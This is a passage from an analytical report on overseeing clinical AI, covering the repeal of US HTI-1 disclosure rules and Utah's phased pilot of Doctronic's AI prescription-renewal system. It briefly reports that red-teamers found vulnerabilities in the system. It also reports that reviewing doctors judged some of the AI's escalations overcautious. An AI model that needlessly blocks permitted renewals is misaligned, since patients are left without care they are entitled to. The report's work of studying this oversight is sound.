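A hospital could use its contract to require the supplier to announce every change to the model or its functions. It could also keep a set of recorded test consultations, including some that mention allergies, and run them through each new version before staff use it. These tests would detect a higher omission rate within a day. To find the problem with the allergy field, someone would also have to read the list of new features and work out which controls they affect.

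### The American disclosure rule and its repeal

In the United States, a federal rule known as HTI-1 required developers to disclose facts about predictive tools, whereas the English standards ask the buyer to assess the risk of using a product. The rule applied to tools in certified medical record software, which hospitals need for some Medicare programmes. It was aimed at tools such as sepsis alerts and probably would not have covered a scribe that only drafted notes.

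From January 2025, developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to apply risk management to their tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the information had to be in plain language and include out-of-scope uses.

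These facts would help anyone writing a hazard log. A hospital could see, for example, that the developer had never tested a model on children. But the facts don't replace the log, because a developer can't tell a hospital how often doctors in its emergency department will catch a mistake.

In December 2025, ONC, the US federal office for health IT, proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the disclosures. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. ONC dropped many other parts of the proposal but went ahead with the removal. The final rule, published in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 28 December. It removes all the source-attribute requirements and the risk-management duty for predictive tools, as The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements,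 Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) explains.

According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, ONC based its reasoning partly on developers' reports that clinical users engaged little with the disclosures. That is plausible, since a nurse who gets a sepsis alert has no time to read about training data. But low use by clinicians is weak evidence that a hospital's safety committee didn't need the disclosures. The people most likely to need them are those who choose the tool and set its threshold, and they may open them only once.

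Hospitals and clinicians objected that the change shifts the work of vetting AI to them, as The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Until then, a hospital can ask for the same 31 facts in its purchase contract. A large hospital group will probably get them, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

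## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah

Doctronic, an American health technology company, has built an AI system that renews prescriptions for patients who have run out of refills. It has been testing the system in Utah since January 2026. ClinGuard and the Clinical Harness require a human signature for every high-risk action, but Utah plans to remove the signature requirement in stages if the results are good enough.

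Normally only a licensed prescriber can renew a prescription, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can arrange for the state to suspend such rules during a limited test. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of one such test. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The agreement runs for 12 months and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

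### From a photo of a label to the pharmacy

A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a national network for prescription data, for a more recent prescription.
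4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a doctor.

The system can't start a treatment or change a dose. The agreement also sets out what happens when it can't or shouldn't decide:

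| Situation | Default |
|---|---|
| The software can't verify the patient or read the prescription | It turns the request away and gives an email address for technical support |
| Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule | A clinician licensed in Utah takes over |
| The case is complex, falls outside the guidelines or contains conflicting information | A doctor takes over |
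| The patient or the pharmacist asks for a doctor | A doctor takes over |
| The drug is a controlled substance or not on the approved list | No renewal |

Most of these defaults send the patient to a clinician, much as the retinal software refers patients whose images it can't read. But under the first one, someone with a torn label and two blood-pressure tablets left gets an email address instead, and missing doses could do more harm than a routine renewal. Utah law allows a pharmacist to dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug that the patient is using and the pharmacy has on file. The software could tell patients about this option.

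The last row lists the hard stops. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, confirms that the system blocks controlled substances. It also reports that an outside team tried to trick the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, but that conclusion does not address what a determined user could obtain.

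### Low-risk drugs, with exceptions

The list has about 190 drugs, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. Clinical experts consulted by the state had several riskier drugs removed before the launch.

The list is in effect a risk tier, and every drug on it gets the same review. It ranges from vitamin D to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots and can cause serious bleeding. It also included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and prednisone, a steroid. Sildenafil and nitroglycerin, a heart nitrate, are both on it, although Partners HealthCare in Boston made prescribing sildenafil with a heart nitrate a hard stop. Renewing either drug is safe only if the system has data showing whether the patient takes the other. Surescripts may provide this, but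 otherwise the system depends on the patient's answer.

Before the launch, Doctronic offered evidence from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or chat. Its AI agreed with the clinician's main diagnosis in 81% of cases and with the treatment plan in 99.2%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is quite a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

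### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the system has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press reports described a stricter Phase 1 than the signed agreement does. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has at least nine classes, so that would come to at least 2,250 prescriptions. The agreement sets Phase 1 at 250 patients in total. With about 190 drugs on the list, doctors may see some drugs once or never before Phase 2.

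Accounts of Phase 2 also differ. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase, but the state has kept to the stricter version in its letters.

In Phase 1, a doctor reads a renewal before it goes out and can stop the patient from getting an unsuitable drug, which lowers P1 in the notation of ISO 14971. In Phase 2, the doctor reads it the next day and can only shorten the time the patient takes the drug, which lowers P2, and somebody first has to reach the patient. A day hardly matters for a cholesterol drug, but it might for a blood thinner in someone who has just started to bleed.

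The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. State officials have written that Doctronic must show consistent safety before Phase 2 begins. They will have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

### Scoring disagreements

In Phase 1, a doctor overrides the AI by rejecting a renewal, and the state asks for more than a count of these overrides. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) explains that each disagreement gets a further review and a risk score from "an established academic scoring procedure", which it does not name. In the analyses Doctronic had sent by about the third month, the scores ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

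Doctronic has to send the Office a monthly report with:

- the number of renewals that the AI accepted and denied;
- how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed;
- trends that the company's doctors have noticed;
- anonymised extracts from a random sample of cases;
- complaints, along with any harm to a patient that the company knows of.

The system must also log every decision point. This log is better than most override logs for drug alerts because it scores disagreements between the AI and the doctor by severity, which distinguishes a missing blood test from a dangerous interaction. But only disagreements get a score, so like any override log it omits problems that both the AI and the doctor overlook. Doctronic also supplies the analyses of these disagreements, so the state needs someone else to rescore a sample.

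### Five months of results

The state has published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, and the doctor considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and the rest overcautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

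| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information first |
| AI escalated (280) | 193 | 87 thought it too cautious |

The 87 cases take some extra time, but the 65 matter more for safety. In Phase 1, a doctor holds back those 65 renewals. In Phase 2, all 65 patients would get their drugs before a doctor objected. In Phase 3, a sample of 5% to 10% would include only three to seven of the 65.

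Many of the 65 renewals that the first doctor queried may have been harmless. A second doctor reviewed them, and in 97% of all cases at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. That means the second doctor agreed with the AI on about 43 of the 65, and about 22 remained in doubt. But if the second doctor looked only at the queried renewals, the review could only raise the agreement rate. If a second doctor had also read the 655 approved renewals and queried one in 20, both doctors would have approved only 86% of the AI's recommendations.

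Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 200 requests, the AI would have recommended renewal in 144, and the 95% confidence interval for the 91% would be about 85% to 95%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, who have an interest in the result. Even a neutral doctor would have worked from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, the doctor wouldn't know about it, and the two would agree. Automation bias could raise agreement further, since the doctor sees the AI's recommendation. By August the Office had begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare. That review would be most informative if the new reviewers talked to some of the patients or read their full medical records, instead of only rereading the AI's notes.

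### What 250 clean cases can show

At about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. Suppose Phase 1 ends with 250 reviewed renewals and no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the probability of n cases in a row without one is

(1 − p)^n

The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

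p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. For 250 cases it gives 1.2%.

| Renewals reviewed, none with a serious error | Highest plausible rate | Serious errors at that rate in 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (Phase 1) | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 (Phases 1 and 2) | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The true rate may be far lower, because the calculation only gives the highest rate that the data can't exclude. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error, there would be a 78% chance of no serious errors in Phase 1 and a 29% chance of none in the first two phases together.

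The 1.2% limit is also optimistic because it holds only if the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch only half, 250 clean cases provide as much evidence as 125 fully checked ones, and the limit rises to 2.4%. The limit also holds for every kind of drug only if the cases are alike. If ten of the 250 patients took a blood thinner, finding no errors among those ten would still be consistent with an error rate of up to about 26% for that kind of drug. (This figure uses the exact formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for small numbers.) A threshold of 250 patients for each drug class would have helped with this second problem.

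Changing the software also weakens the evidence. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now escalates. The old version would have sent those requests to a doctor, so its clean record would provide no evidence about them. The state doesn't seem to be pressing for more approvals. It called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

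Phase 3 would catch rare errors slowly. Suppose the system issues 10,000 renewals a month and ten contain a serious error. A 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance. Reviewers would do better to check all renewals of the riskiest drugs and very few of vitamin D.

None of this shows whether the AI is worse than current practice. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little checking, and nobody in the pilot has measured their error rate. Patients who can't get a renewal may also stop taking a drug they need. The Office acknowledged on its status page that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

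### The Medical Licensing Board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office to recommend suspending the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it launched. They argued that every refill requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and new interactions, and that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

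The state refused the next day. Officials replied that practising clinicians had vetted the plan, that the AI does its own assessment, and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They invited the Board to examine the data and future proposals, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

The reply is a good answer for Phase 1, because a system that needs a doctor's approval for every renewal is probably not much more dangerous than the queue it replaces. It is weaker for the later phases, which are the purpose of the pilot. In those phases, the AI alone would make the assessment the Board wants, and it can't examine anyone or take their blood pressure. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made a similar point to the Office in May, warning that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

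### Agreement is not safety

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected in June to any move towards renewing prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. It argued that agreement rates can't by themselves show that the AI is safe to work alone, and that reviewers may trust the AI too much. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically important problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or serves some patient groups worse than others.

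The college addressed its letter to the Medical Licensing Board and copied the Office's director, Zach Boyd. The independent review is the closest the state has come to an answer. It could meet the demand for outside evidence, but only if the state publishes the method and the number of cases along with the percentages.

### Who pays for a mistake

Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, is more sympathetic to the pilot. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she argues that it deserves careful analysis because many patients struggle to see a doctor and many long-term prescriptions change little over time. She told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that most of the drugs are low-risk.

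One of her concerns is accountability. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it, but it is unclear whether a court would hold the company behind an AI to the same standard. The agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, but the licensing division promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals they left to the AI. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for the system, yet its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200.

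In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. That would remove the contractual obstacles, but a court would still have to decide what standard of care applies to software.

Her other worry is scope creep, in which a vendor makes significant changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. This is a realistic concern in Utah. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add drugs it had left out for safety, including injectables for diabetes. Under the agreement, the Office's director can amend the plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, and adding a drug does not require a new Phase 1.

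### Renewing without the medical record

The May memorandum mainly concerned whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it doesn't reliably show declining kidney function, a new pregnancy or a doctor's recent decision to stop the drug. The patient's own doctor may not know about the renewal. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to inform their doctors, although it sends its renewals to Surescripts.

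The Office considered three options:

- **A:** The system may renew only if it can retrieve the record or the patient accepts a free video appointment.
- **B:** Doctronic must recommend one of these on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declines.
- **C:** Nothing changes.

It recommended B. It argued mainly that other ways of getting refills work with no more information. Pharmacists in most states can give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for people they have never met. It also argued that A would exclude patients without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of adults in Utah.

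The comparison with pharmacists and telehealth doctors is fair up to a point, but the Office itself noted that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. The Office also conceded that missing information matters most in the care of chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. The 22% figure probably overstates the downside of Option A, since those patients could take the free appointment.

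The reasoning is weakest on the drugs themselves. The Office argued that a full record would add little, because the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin, and the memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to it. Later in the same document, the Office proposed a set of extra safeguards for drugs still on the list:

| Drug | Proposed safeguard |
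|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel | Questions about bleeding before every refill, with any "yes" going to a doctor; a first supply of 30 days; a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year; current laboratory values on file |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a visit at day 60 and every quarter |
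| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; a visit at day 90 |

These are sensible, and they bring the single tier closer to a system of several tiers. But they are hard to reconcile with Option B. If the system can't release apixaban without current laboratory values, a patient who refuses to share any record can't have it renewed unless the results come from another source. The Office has therefore come close to recommending Option A for the riskiest drugs.

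### Still in Phase 1

The pilot was still in Phase 1 in October 2026, nine months after its launch. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo, reported that a doctor had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The first 12 months of the agreement ended that month, so Phases 2 and 3 would have to run under the extension or a new agreement.

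Utah can waive only its own rules, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, who co-wrote a commentary on the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, told the University of Illinois News Bureau that the pilot may violate federal law and that the FDA had so far taken no enforcement action. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* explains that Gerke and her colleagues ask whether the FDA needs to review the system as a medical device before it is used.

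The American exemption for decision-support software would be a poor fit for the later phases, because in Phase 3 no professional would review most renewals. The FDA's restraint is an enforcement choice that the agency could reverse.

### Three more pilots and outside evaluators

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more clinical pilots that the Office announced on 5 October 2026. In one, Expect Fitness's AI drafts exercise plans for women with pelvic-floor problems, and physical therapists review the plans at first.

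August AI's pilot is similar to Doctronic's. It renews non-controlled drugs for adults whose condition is stable, also for 30, 60 or 90 days, and checks each request against Surescripts. It also screens patients for suicidal thoughts, which is useful before sending them a 90-day supply of tablets. Prescribers initially review refills before they reach the patient, and review them afterwards only in later phases.

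Nolla Health's system goes further than renewal because it can issue a patient's first prescription for a drug. Adults with mild or moderate acne photograph their faces, and the AI may choose from a set of treatments applied to the skin. In the FDA drug guidance's terms, the decision consequence is lower than for Doctronic's heart drugs, but the model influence is higher because no doctor has already made the diagnosis or picked the treatment. Doctors check the prescriptions at first, and may later review some of them after they are issued. In KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), Boyd said that acne was common and "comparatively low risk".

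KPCW also reports that third-party evaluators will help oversee the pilots. The state signed agreements with large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, to test AI tools and report their findings. Outside evaluators could send the system invented patients with known problems, such as a man who takes nitroglycerin and asks for sildenafil, and count how many requests it approves, a count that Doctronic's agreement rates can't provide. They could use the same cases to measure how often the reviewing doctors catch the problems.
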